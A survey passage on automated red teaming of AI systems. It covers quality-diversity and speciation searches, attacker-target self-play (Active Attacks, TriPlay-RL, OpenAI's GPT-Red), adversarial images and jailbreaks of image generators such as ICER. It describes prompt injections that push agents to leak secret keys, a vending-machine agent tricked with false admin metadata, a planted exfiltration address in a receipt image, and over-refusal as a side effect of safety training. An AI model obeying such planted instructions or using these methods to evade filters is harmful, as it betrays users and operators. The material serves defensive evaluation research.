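Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove that even when the grid is complete, the share of cells tested and repaired does not limit how severe the worst remaining failure can be, because that failure may be in the one cell left out. They illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities. After they had found and repaired 55% of the cells, the worst remaining failure was 95% as severe as the original worst, and it was still 95% as severe after they had repaired 82%. At 96% coverage, it was 62% as severe.

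A guarantee about the worst case needs information about the attacks between the tested ones. Suppose severity can change by at most L for each unit of distance between attacks, every possible attack lies within distance r of a tested one, and no tested attack has a severity above ε. Then

worst severity ≤ ε + L · r

For prompts, no one knows L or has a distance that reliably tracks how a target will behave. Two prompts in the same cell can differ a great deal, and the archive records only the strongest attack found so far, which may not be the strongest in the cell.

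Shihab and Afrin also question whether small grids need evolution. They tested real process reward models, which score the steps in another model's reasoning, on a grid of 25 cells. With the same budget, trying every cell in turn found failures in 48% of cells, MAP-Elites in 40%, and a search for the single best attack in 12%. Evolution is more useful when a grid is too large to search thoroughly or when a good attack in one cell helps find attacks in others.

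The choice of grid can even change how safe a single target appears. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) found that the share of filled cells exceeding a harm threshold was 93.9% for Llama-3-8B, 64.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and zero for GPT-5-mini. T-MAP, however, got GPT-5-mini to carry out harmful tasks in 57.8% of its cells. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different grids, judges and search methods, and only T-MAP gave the target tools. But a developer who had seen only the first result could easily have concluded that GPT-5-mini was safe.

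### Letting the categories emerge

One partial answer is to add variation that the grid does not specify. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) mutates prompts to suit different personas, from security experts to ordinary users, and generates new personas during the search. This can widen the range of attacks within a cell but doesn't add cells.

Shelar and Desell don't use a grid. They build on *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), which divides prompts into species so that the search doesn't converge on one kind of attack. The search groups similar prompts into species as it runs, and a prompt unlike any other can start a new species. It stops choosing parents from species that no longer improve.

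They compared two measures of similarity, the cosine similarity of embeddings and a language model's judgement of whether each prompt implies the other. They also compared two ways of forming species. In the first, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' fittest member. The second links neighbouring prompts into chains, so prompts A and C can end up in the same species if both are close to B, even if they have little in common with each other.

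Each combination had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, starting from the same 50 prompts. The highest-scoring prompts became less varied in meaning under every combination, and having more species did not reliably prevent this. With embeddings, most species stayed on one topic, while implication combined with chaining produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics. The fitness differences between the two ways of forming species were too uncertain to show that either was better.

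This is the closest evolutionary search has come to discovering its own categories, but the species mostly reflect the topics of the starting prompts. People still decide what counts as similar, and Shelar and Desell point out that differently worded prompts don't necessarily make the target behave differently. Grouping attacks by what the target does might work better. T-MAP does a simple version of this by counting distinct tool sequences, but it uses the count only to assess the results, and its search still fills a fixed grid.

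## Training attacker and target against each other

Novelty rewards and grids of categories discourage an attacker from repeating itself. A developer can also do this by training the target, because once the target learns to resist an attack, the attacker is no longer rewarded for it and has to find another.

The earlier example with three kinds of attack shows the effect. At β = 0.05, the optimal attacker writes role-play 98% of the time. Suppose the developer trains the target until role-play succeeds only 5% of the time, then does the same with false claims of authority. The formula for p* gives the optimal attacker at each stage:

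| Target | Role-play | False authority | Blunt requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 2% | under 0.001% | 89% |
| Trained against role-play | under 0.001% | over 99.9% | 0.02% | 60% |
| Trained against both | 1% | 9% | 90% | 5% |

The first two attackers have each collapsed onto a different attack, so a developer who keeps both outputs has found two weaknesses. Training against a changing target can therefore produce a varied collection of attacks even if each attacker is repetitive.

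### Safety training between rounds

Active Attacks, the method of Yun and colleagues, follows this plan. A GFlowNet attacker trains for a while against a small chat model, and the system stores every attack that scores above a threshold. Then the system pauses to make two changes:

1. The target writes a refusal to each stored attack, under an explicit instruction to refuse. It then trains on the attacks and refusals without that instruction.
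2. The attacker goes back to its starting weights, and the system empties its replay buffer.

The store of successful attacks survives each reset. After five rounds, an attacker learns to imitate the attacks collected in all of them.

The reset matters because a collapsed attacker is a poor starting point for finding new attacks. In the example, the first attacker makes false claims of authority in about 2% of its attacks, so a batch of 16 has roughly a 70% chance of containing none. The starting model makes them in 9% of its attacks, which lowers that chance to 22%.

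To test how useful the attacks were for safety training, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four small targets on 1,024 attacks from each method, then exposed the copies to attacks from all the methods. The original targets resisted 40% of attacks on average. Copies trained on plain reinforcement learning's attacks resisted 81%, those trained on the GFlowNet's attacks 91%, and those trained on Active Attacks' output 99.7%. The additional safety training increased training time by about 6%. The attacks' variety across harm categories rose with each round and levelled off after five.

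The abstract reports a more dramatic figure, an improvement in "cross-attack success rates" from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. The two rates come from opposite pairings. The GFlowNet attacker succeeded in 0.07% of attacks on a target trained on Active Attacks' output, and the Active Attacks attacker succeeded in 31.28% of attacks on a target trained on the GFlowNet's output. The difference is not an improvement, because both the attacker and the target changed. The ratio combines the strength of an attacker with the value of its attacks as training data, and comparing the attackers alone would require testing both on the same target. The pairings do show that a target trained on the GFlowNet's attacks was still vulnerable to Active Attacks, while a target trained on Active Attacks' output was barely vulnerable to the GFlowNet.

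Yun and colleagues also trained nine larger models on attacks they had collected against a target with 1.5 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B then resisted 99% of the test attacks, compared with 71% after training on the GFlowNet's attacks. Training on either set protected Llama-3.1-8B equally well.

None of these tests let an attacker adapt to the finished target. The method may also teach the target to refuse some questions needlessly. One successful attack that Yun and colleagues print is "Is it wrong to dislike someone from a different race?", which a user might well ask in good faith. A target that learns to refuse it could start refusing other moral questions. Scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, but those benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so they would probably miss such refusals.

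### Self-play as a game

Active Attacks alternates long periods of attack with short periods of defence, whereas in self-play the target learns throughout training.

In *Evolving Diverse Red-Team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) had attackers and targets talk over several turns. More toxic replies from the target raise the attackers' reward and lower the target's. The system keeps earlier attackers and targets and trains new ones against a mixture of opponents. It also uses a measure of diversity to discourage the attackers from converging.

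In *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues used one language model as both attacker and target. The model writes an attack, then responds to it as the target, and a separate judge decides which role won. In the earlier comparison of strategies, its attacks were far more varied than those of an attacker trained alone.

Both systems treat red teaming as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Liu and colleagues use this to prove a safety guarantee, and the central idea takes only a few lines. Let v(a, t) be the success rate of attacker a against target t. At a Nash equilibrium, a pair (a*, t*) in which neither side can do better by changing alone,

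v(a, t*) ≤ v(a*, t*) ≤ v(a*, t), for every attacker a and target t

If some possible target t₀ never fails, then v(a*, t₀) = 0. It follows that v(a*, t*) = 0, so no attacker can succeed against t*.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because training may never reach an equilibrium, and an attacker's failure to find a successful attack doesn't prove that none exists. A target that refuses every request would also meet the guarantee, but it would be useless. Training a single model in both roles also gives the target practice at writing attacks, which is why OpenAI keeps its trained attacker separate from its products.

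### Training the judge as well

In both systems the judge stays fixed while the attacker learns. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge. It updates one role at a time, first the attacker, then the target, then the judge.

The attacker receives a harmful request and rewrites it in a disguised form. It earns a reward for success against several targets and for keeping the meaning of the original request, and it pays a penalty for resembling earlier successes in wording or meaning. For a similarity of x, the penalty before weighting is

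e^(kx) − 1, with k = ln(11/6)

The penalty is 0.83 for an exact copy and 0.35 for an attack with a similarity of 0.5. It rises faster than similarity, so it mainly discourages near-copies.

The target scores −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful reply. This discourages blanket refusal, but the particular numbers matter. If an attempt to help has a probability q of being unsafe and is otherwise helpful, its expected score is

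(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Answering is better than refusing whenever q, the probability of an unsafe reply, is below one half. A target that cannot predict whether its answer will be safe would therefore do best to answer even when that probability is 40%. A larger penalty for unsafe replies would lower the threshold. With a penalty of −9, for example, answering would be better only when q was below 10%.

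The judge learns to sort replies into the same three classes. Its labels come from majority votes among outside models, so it isn't rewarded for a win by either the attacker or the target. These labels let it learn from the new attacks and replies that training produces, but it will also learn any mistakes the outside models share.

Tan and colleagues started with 200 harmful requests and nine ways of disguising them. Over 3,200 training steps, the largest attacker's success rate per attack rose from 22% to 68% on Qwen3-8B and from 13% to 32% on a DeepSeek model of the same size. Over ten rounds of training, the largest target's failure rate fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. The target's scores on mathematics, coding and science stayed about the same.

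### Cycling and forgetting

Two models that train against each other can also go round in circles. Suppose a target can guard against only one of two tricks at a time. The attacker uses role-play with probability p and false authority otherwise, while the target guards against role-play with probability q and against false authority otherwise. An attack succeeds when the target is guarding against the other trick:

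success rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The attacker gains from using more role-play when q is below one half, and the target gains from guarding against it more often when p is above one half. If both adjust in very small steps, each in proportion to what it stands to gain, p and q move in a circle around the point where both are one half. Each side keeps adapting to its current opponent, but neither has made any progress after a full circle.

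A real target can escape this cycle by learning the second defence without losing the first. If it forgets the first, the attacker can reuse its old attack. Training on old attacks alongside new ones reduces this risk, which is one reason Yun and colleagues train the final target on attacks from every round. Tan and colleagues train their target on attacks from the latest attacker. Its failure rates on fixed benchmarks fluctuated as they fell, which could reflect some forgetting or ordinary noise.

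Researchers can't tell from a rise and fall in the attacker's success rate during training whether the models are improving or cycling. To find out, they need to test saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the target. Wallace and colleagues did this on tasks like the PIN example, using an attacker that OpenAI had not trained to refuse and a smaller GPT-5 series model as the target.

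During that experiment, the attacker's success rate climbed when it found a strategy and dipped when the target learned to resist it. The attacker made blunt attempts to override the system message early on and later imitated the target's private reasoning. When Wallace and colleagues compared saved versions of the models, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the target. The target's resistance to separate test attacks also rose fairly steadily. These results suggest that both models were making real progress, at least on these tasks.

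The same experiments give the clearest evidence that training the attacker helps the target. Wallace and colleagues trained targets against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model with no access to the target, a prompted model that could query the target, and a model that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most resistant target, and did so fastest. When they trained only the attacker, it became effective mainly against the target it trained on, did worse against others, and was more likely to collapse.

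### The seven steps of GPT-Red

GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies self-play on a much larger scale. It started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 series model. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented training run devoted to safety. Each round has seven steps:

1. The system picks a scenario, with a conversation, a set of files and one target from a population of models.
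2. It chooses one place where the attacker can insert text, usually the result of a tool, and a goal such as getting the target to send a secret key to an outside server. It also gives the attacker some context, such as the user's latest message.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the target, revises them and submits a final attack. The system discards the target's replies to the drafts.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
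5. The system inserts the valid attack at the chosen place, and the target continues its task from there.
6. The system scores the attacker and the target.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Most scenarios come from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models to browse, write code or work with email. This gives the attacker a wide range of realistic settings and trains the target to resist attacks during the kinds of tasks it will be used for.

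Limiting the attacker to a single insertion point keeps the attacks realistic. If the target is searching the web, the attacker can replace one search result but cannot change how the search tool works. If the target is making slides, the attacker can alter a downloaded market report but not the file where the user keeps instructions for the agent. An attacker with more freedom could succeed by changing things no outsider could reach, and the target would learn little of use from those attacks.

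Programs and language models check that an attack respects these limits and any rules on length or format. Jailbreaks must pass two more tests. The system rejects an attack that already contains the harmful information and only asks for a translation or similar change, because the reply would give the user nothing new. It also rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker earns a reward if the target carries out the planted instruction. The target has to ignore that instruction and also complete the user's original task. If the target stops work at the first suspicious sentence, the attacker gains nothing but the target also fails, so the game is not zero-sum and refusing everything is not a solution.

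Training also taught GPT-Red to use its queries systematically. In one test, the target had a secret four-digit PIN. GPT-Red found it by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and working out which group contained the PIN. With ten equal groups each time, this method would take only four steps to find one PIN among 10,000.

### One target or many

In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues ran self-play with a single target, and the attacker often narrowed to one class of attack even though the target was learning too. One plausible explanation is that the attacker can reword a trick faster than the target learns to recognise it, so the trick keeps earning rewards and the attacker never has to switch to another. Active Attacks avoids this by training the target on a large store of attacks before letting the attacker resume.

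Wallace and colleagues solved the problem by using a population of targets, including some that resisted different kinds of attack. Suppose there are three targets, each vulnerable to a different trick. An attacker that always uses role-play succeeds against one target in three, while one that tests the target first can choose the right trick every time. With only one target, testing would bring no such advantage, because the same trick would always work.

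Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker had learned to adapt by training an early version against nine frozen models, then trying the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker was fitting them to particular targets. Failed transfer is weaker evidence that the attacks were varied, since two wordings of the same trick can each work on a different model. Wallace and colleagues judged the attacks within a single scenario to be strongly diverse, based on their own reading of them.

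The population seems to have produced a more general attacker. GPT-Red succeeded against a vending machine agent in OpenAI's office, which ran on software that GPT-Red had not trained on. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make a message appear to come from an administrator.

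### The effect on GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red had finished training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6, the production model. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a fixed attacker rather than through self-play with GPT-Red, though this attacker was much stronger than a prompted model.

The results vary widely with the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share resisted |
|---|---|
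| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 99.95% |
| Imitations of the target's private reasoning | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| GPT-Red's new indirect attacks in scenarios from a 2025 competition | over 96% |
| Unusually strong or unfamiliar indirect attacks | just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test set |
| Human attacks from the same competition | 100%, after correcting one grading error |

The first row corresponds to the 0.05% failure rate that OpenAI announced. The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is for one class of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered. OpenAI then trained on attacks of this class, so the result shows that OpenAI can largely fix a weakness once it knows about it.

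The range from just over 50% to 89% is more informative about unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area, such as web search, out of training, along with all the scenarios in which the target works as a coding agent. The results show that training on weaker attacks gives incomplete protection against stronger ones. They aren't estimates of how often GPT-5.6 fails in ordinary use, because the tests are deliberately hard.

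The human attacks were a fixed set written against older models, so GPT-5.6's perfect score on them is little evidence of how well it would resist people who could adapt their attacks to it.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 for comparison because its training did not include attacks from strong automated attackers, but GPT-5.6 differs from it in many other ways. The controlled experiments with smaller models support a causal effect but do not measure its size in GPT-5.6.

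GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. The last two gaps may have affected a later test result. According to *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the versions released in ChatGPT that month, the new versions resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI regards those results as directional because it is still changing the test. It also looked for jailbreaks by other means, and reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests.

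### GPT-6 and the limits of one attacker

OpenAI continued the approach with its next generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections and 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect ones, up from 96.23%. Other GPT-6 models may not resist indirect injections as well. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones, about fourteen times Astra's failure rate.

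A target can resist one attacker very well by learning that attacker's habits. A test by the security company Gray Swan gives some idea of how far Astra's improvement extends beyond GPT-Red. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions in 2026. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would work was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two tests use different units, but they can be roughly compared by assuming that every attempt had the same independent chance of success. In that case, 27.0% over 15 attempts would mean 2.1% per attempt, and 8.5% would mean 0.6%. The failure rate would then have fallen by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 18 for GPT-Red's indirect attacks (from 3.77% to 0.21%). Real attempts vary in their chance of success and are not independent, and the two tests also use different scenarios. Still, the contrast is what we would expect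 if some of Astra's gain were specific to GPT-Red and some were more general.

OpenAI addresses this problem for jailbreaks by testing with attackers that did not supply training data. These attackers wrote half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, and a second test uses different attackers that adapt over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models in the second test, which is better evidence of general resistance than a high score against GPT-Red would be.

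A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did well on tests for needless refusals, but gives no figures for those tests. OpenAI also found that Astra responded more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 and made fewer unnecessary refusals. Blanket refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, even if some harmless requests still trigger a defence.

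Wallace and colleagues expect more resistant models to provide a better training signal for stronger attackers, which would in turn improve later models. But an attacker that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of no successes in 1,000, and it learns little from reinforcement learning when every attempt earns zero reward. Partial scores, easier targets in the population and longer searches within each attempt could all supply more signal. Without them, an attacker facing a target that almost always wins would nearly stop learning, even if the target still had weaknesses.

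## Image generators as attackers, and image models as targets

Nearly all the attackers described so far write text to make another model write something it shouldn't. A model that takes images can also fail by misreading a picture, no matter how well its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. Images also make judging harder, because the judge has to know what a picture shows to decide whether the target misread it, and a judge that is itself a vision model may make the same mistake.

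### Fooling images

Attacks of this kind are older than language-model red teaming. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used evolutionary search to make pictures that an image classifier would label with high confidence. Their main target was AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The search used MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity algorithm that Rainbow Teaming later adapted, with one cell to store a picture for each class. At each step it randomly altered a stored picture. The new picture replaced the stored one in every class where AlexNet gave the new picture higher confidence.

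When the search changed pixels one by one, the results looked like static, and the median confidence across classes was 21.6% after 20,000 generations. In a second version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical or repeating patterns. The median confidence reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. People would not recognise most of these pictures, but the label often makes some sense once they know it. The picture labelled "starfish", for example, has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

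Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this happens because a classifier learns to estimate p(y | x), the probability of each label y for a picture x, but not p(x), the probability of meeting such a picture at all. The classifier has to divide all possible pictures among its classes, so a pattern unlike any photograph can fall deep inside the region for "starfish".

Training on the fooling images gave mixed results. After Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for them and retrained the ImageNet network, a new search reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. But the network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class, apparently because it had learned to detect pictures drawn by the same kind of small network that drew the fooling images. After 15 rounds of retraining a classifier of handwritten digits, new searches still found unrecognisable pictures that it labelled with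 99.99% confidence.

### Searching inside an image generator

Fooling images have no correct label, so they can't show that a classifier fails on real objects. The usual way to show that is to add noise to a real photograph, too faint for people to notice. If x is the photograph, the attacker looks for an x′ that the target labels differently, subject to

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε makes judging easy, since such a small change can't turn a stop sign into anything else. But it also confines the attacker to near-copies of existing photographs. Some defences use this restriction to provide a certificate, which is a proof that no change smaller than ε can alter the model's label for a given picture.

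Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the limit and made new pictures from scratch. Their generator g(z, y) turns a label y and a list of random numbers z, called the latent input, into a picture. The latent input settles whatever the label leaves open, such as the slant of a digit. Suppose the attacker wants a 3 that the target reads as an 8. It holds the label at 3 and adjusts z to minimise

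L = −log f(8 | g(z, 3)) − λ₂ log c(3 | g(z, 3)) + λ₁D(z, z⁰)

Here f is the probability the target assigns to a label, and c is the probability a second classifier assigns. The first term falls as the target assigns a higher probability to 8. On its own, that term would reward the attacker for drawing an actual 8, which the target would classify correctly. The second term discourages this by requiring the second classifier to label the image a 3, which works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes.

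The last term, the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) over the coordinates of z, keeps the search near a random starting point, z⁰. Song and colleagues included it because the search might otherwise end at the same picture every time, another case of mode collapse.

Five crowdworkers labelled each picture, and the attack counted as a success only if the majority chose the intended label. Against two certified defences for handwritten digits, 86.6% and 88.8% of the pictures succeeded. The certificates guarantee that noise with ε = 0.1 can succeed on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of digits respectively. The attack doesn't refute those guarantees, because they cover only small changes to existing pictures.

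Every picture in the test had already fooled the target, so these success rates measure how often the generator drew what it was supposed to draw. For the digit 1, only 48% and 57% of the pictures passed the human check.

The attacks transferred moderately well. Pictures made to fool one digit classifier lowered the accuracy of five others from at least 95.8% to between 77.1% and 95.1%. *NatADiff* (2025) replaces the older generator with a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in many steps. The paper reports much better transfer, and its pictures were statistically closer to natural photographs that classifiers misclassify.

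Such pictures can still look artificial. When Song and colleagues paired their digits with real ones, workers picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time against one of the defences, where guessing would give 50%. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate photographs altered by six later attacks that set no limit on noise, three of which use diffusion models. None of the attacks produced pictures that passed as unmodified. This matters a lot to an attacker who has to escape notice, but less to a developer who wants to know whether the target can recognise an object.

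### Realistic test images

Diffusion models also let developers vary one feature of a scene at a time. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to draw pictures such as a backpack in a wheat field, combining 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to text, recognised about 94% to 96% of the objects, so most of the pictures were easy. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the pictures that four models all got wrong.

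After a first check by graduate students, 679 crowdworkers confirmed the labels, with 91% agreement. The standard was fairly generous, since they could accept a picture if they recognised the named object or if the object shown could be used as one. The final set has 4,835 pictures. The last column of the table gives accuracy on real ImageNet photographs chosen for the same shared failures.

| Target | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Real photographs chosen the same way |
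|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% | not reported |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The drops are large, but much of that is due to how the images were selected. Real photographs selected the same way were even harder. The results show that models share many failures, but not how often an odd background causes one. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures, had an easier task than the classifiers because they only had to choose between the right label and the wrong label that CLIP rated most likely. LLaVA did no better than guessing between the two.

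The generator's main advantages are low cost and control over what changes between images. Adding easy pictures from the same pool to the training data also raised a small classifier's accuracy, from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D and from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet, a separate set of real photographs.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) changed scenes gradually. They trained small sets of extra weights that push a diffusion model towards a condition such as snow, then varied the scale s by which those weights are multiplied. A classifier's failure point is the smallest s at which it mislabels a picture. Across 14 kinds of change and more than 40 classifiers, the ranking of classifiers depended on both the kind and the severity of the change, so a test with only one level of snow could easily favour the wrong model.

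If heavy snow completely hides an object in a picture, the classifier isn't at fault for missing it. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter to remove such pictures and tested it on human-labelled pictures. It caught 88% of the bad pictures and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based on CLIP caught 90% but removed 36% of the good ones. Many of those were hard to classify, so removing them hid failures and made the classifier under test look more accurate than it was.

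### Seeing what is expected

Newer vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, still make perceptual mistakes. One way to expose these mistakes is to show the models something that contradicts what they have learned to expect, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs. *CDH-Bench* (2026) pairs such pictures with ordinary ones. Nearly every model did worse on the unusual pictures, including the leading models of early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest overall drop in one format, but this may partly reflect a weak starting point, since its 87.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures was the lowest among the leading models.

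*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests models on edited pictures and finds counting and fashion especially difficult. Models often gave the answer that would normally be right, even though the picture contradicted it. They generally did better on the unedited versions, so the questions were answerable.

Image generators may share their targets' biases. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), the generator often failed to produce the unusual picture requested, and many pictures had to be discarded. Some were ambiguous or of poor quality, but the failures are also consistent with a bias toward familiar shapes and colours. If so, a generator will be least reliable at producing the unusual images that its target is most likely to get wrong.

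Some failures depend on the picture and the question together. *VLTest* (2026) converts a picture into a grid of codes, changes some of the codes and decodes the result, while another component rewrites the question. It filters out changes that would probably alter the right answer before it queries the target. It tests the changed picture and the changed question separately before testing them together, which helps identify failures that appear only when both change.

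An attacker can use existing pictures instead of making new ones. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate questions about existing pictures, rewarding it when the target model answered incorrectly. This approach can find weaknesses in counting and spatial reasoning, but only those that the available pictures expose.

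### Language models against image generators

When the target is an image generator, the attacker usually writes a prompt that must get past any filter and still produce a picture with the forbidden content. These aims conflict because wording mild enough to pass the filter may produce an equally mild picture. *GenBreak* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if it meets both conditions. If 60% of prompts pass the filter and 10% of those produce a harmful picture, the attack success rate is 6%.

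Varied prompts can also lead to nearly identical pictures, so *GenBreak* measures the variety of the pictures separately. A judge that reads only the prompt may miss harm that appears only in the picture. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) deals with such cases and gives both the attacker and the judge access to the picture.

ICER, the system that Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, adds a third condition. The new picture must resemble the one that the original prompt produced, so that the attacker can't succeed by getting some unrelated unsafe image. For an original prompt P and a rewritten prompt P*, which give the pictures I and I*, the score is

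f(P*) = 1[E(I*) ≥ τ] · 1[sim(I, I*) ≥ ρ]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. E is a classifier's score for unsafe content, and sim is the cosine similarity of the pictures' embeddings.

Like FLIRT, ICER shows its attacker examples of earlier prompts, but it draws them from a growing library. Each round works as follows:

1. ICER draws a random number for each stored example from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and picks the three examples with the highest numbers.
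2. A small language model, Zephyr-7B, uses them to write new versions of the prompt.
3. The target draws the pictures, and automatic judges check similarity and unsafe content.
4. A success adds 1 to α for each example used. A near miss raises both α and β, and an off-topic picture raises only β.
5. Successes and near misses join the library.

This method, called Thompson sampling, gives untried examples a chance, as the random draws in Capital One's system do. Suppose an old example has α = 9 and β = 3, for an average of 0.75. A new one starts with α = β = 1, which makes every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. The new example gets the higher number a quarter of the time.

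Chin and colleagues tested ICER on six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with a different defence. Most of these defences try to remove a concept from the model or steer generation away from it. The test used 466 prompts related to nudity and 216 related to violence, all of which had failed against the targets before being rewritten. ICER made up to about 30 attempts per original prompt, with three pictures per attempt. It found a working rewrite for 18% to 57% of the nudity prompts and 23% to 62% of the violence prompts, depending on the defence. It beat all seven earlier methods in every case, by between 6 and 23 percentage points.

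The library accounts for a substantial part of the gain. In a single pass through the nudity prompts, it raised the success rate against one defence from 15.2% to 24.3%. How ICER chooses examples matters less. Over a full run against the same defence, the success rate was 43.4% with random choice and 48.7% with Thompson sampling.

ICER has more trouble with a filter that blocks pictures, because a blocked picture gives it no score to learn from. With Stable Diffusion's safety filter switched on, ICER's success rate on nudity was 73.2%, only four points above FLIRT's. Of the prompts that had beaten four of the defences, about 36% also worked on DALL·E 3 and 41% on Midjourney, both commercial systems. Both rates apply to prompts already selected for strength, and the systems are now several years old.

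ICER's prompts were also more varied than those of other methods. A language model sorted the successful nudity prompts into seven strategies. The effective number of strategies (2^H, as before) was 5.41 for ICER, 2.38 for FLIRT, and 1.61 for ICER without its library. However, the three most common strategies cover roughly three-quarters of ICER's prompts, and all three involve presenting the request as a matter of art or style. ICER's prompts would look much less varied if the strategies were grouped more coarsely.

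The results depend heavily on the judge's thresholds. Chin and colleagues set the similarity threshold ρ at 0.7, partly because 98 people rated pairs of pictures as much less alike at 0.6. Against one defence, the success rate for nudity was 67.4% at a threshold of 0.5, 49.8% at 0.7 and 14.4% at 0.8. They also raised the nudity classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 because 0.5 gave many false alarms. As a further check, GPT-4o classified 95 of 100 pictures as fulfilling the specific intent of the original prompt.

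ICER's prompts are readable, unlike those from methods that optimise tokens directly. *AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model that also writes readable prompts, and reports generating them nearly a thousand times faster than earlier methods. Generators that produce better images don't seem to be better protected. In a smaller test by Chin and colleagues, ICER succeeded on 68% of prompts against the larger generator SDXL and 82% against FLUX, both with the same concept-removal defence.

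### Image attacks on assistants and agents

An attacker can also use an image generator against a model that reads both pictures and text. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), the attacker is a vision-language model that writes a prompt for an image generator and a message to accompany the picture. The system first improves the attacker's written instructions while its weights stay fixed, then trains the weights by reinforcement learning. In *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026), a language model builds a tree of strategies, deciding at each point whether to refine a promising strategy or start a new branch.

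*STARE* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains the image generator too. The attacker needs white-box access to the generator but only query access to the target. The paper reports a 68% improvement in attack success rate over earlier methods. Training also concentrated harmful concepts in the early steps of generation and harmful details in the late steps, so a defence that checks only one stage could miss one of the two.

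These attacks aim mainly to elicit harmful replies, whereas GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, uses pictures for indirect prompt injection. In the image tasks that Wallace and colleagues describe, GPT-Red can call OpenAI's Images 2.0 generator and revise the result, but its final attack must be only a picture. In some tasks, an agent operates a computer using screenshots, and GPT-Red can change one part of a web page, such as a banner advertisement or a comment. In others, the agent searches the web or retrieves documents, and GPT-Red adds or replaces a picture in the results.

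A replacement image must keep the original task solvable. If the user has asked about figures in a scanned financial document, the new scan must preserve those figures and any labels needed to understand them. Otherwise, the target could fail because the information was missing, and training would penalize it for a failure it couldn't prevent. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic receipt from the coffee shop in the scenario, printed with a web address for sending out data.

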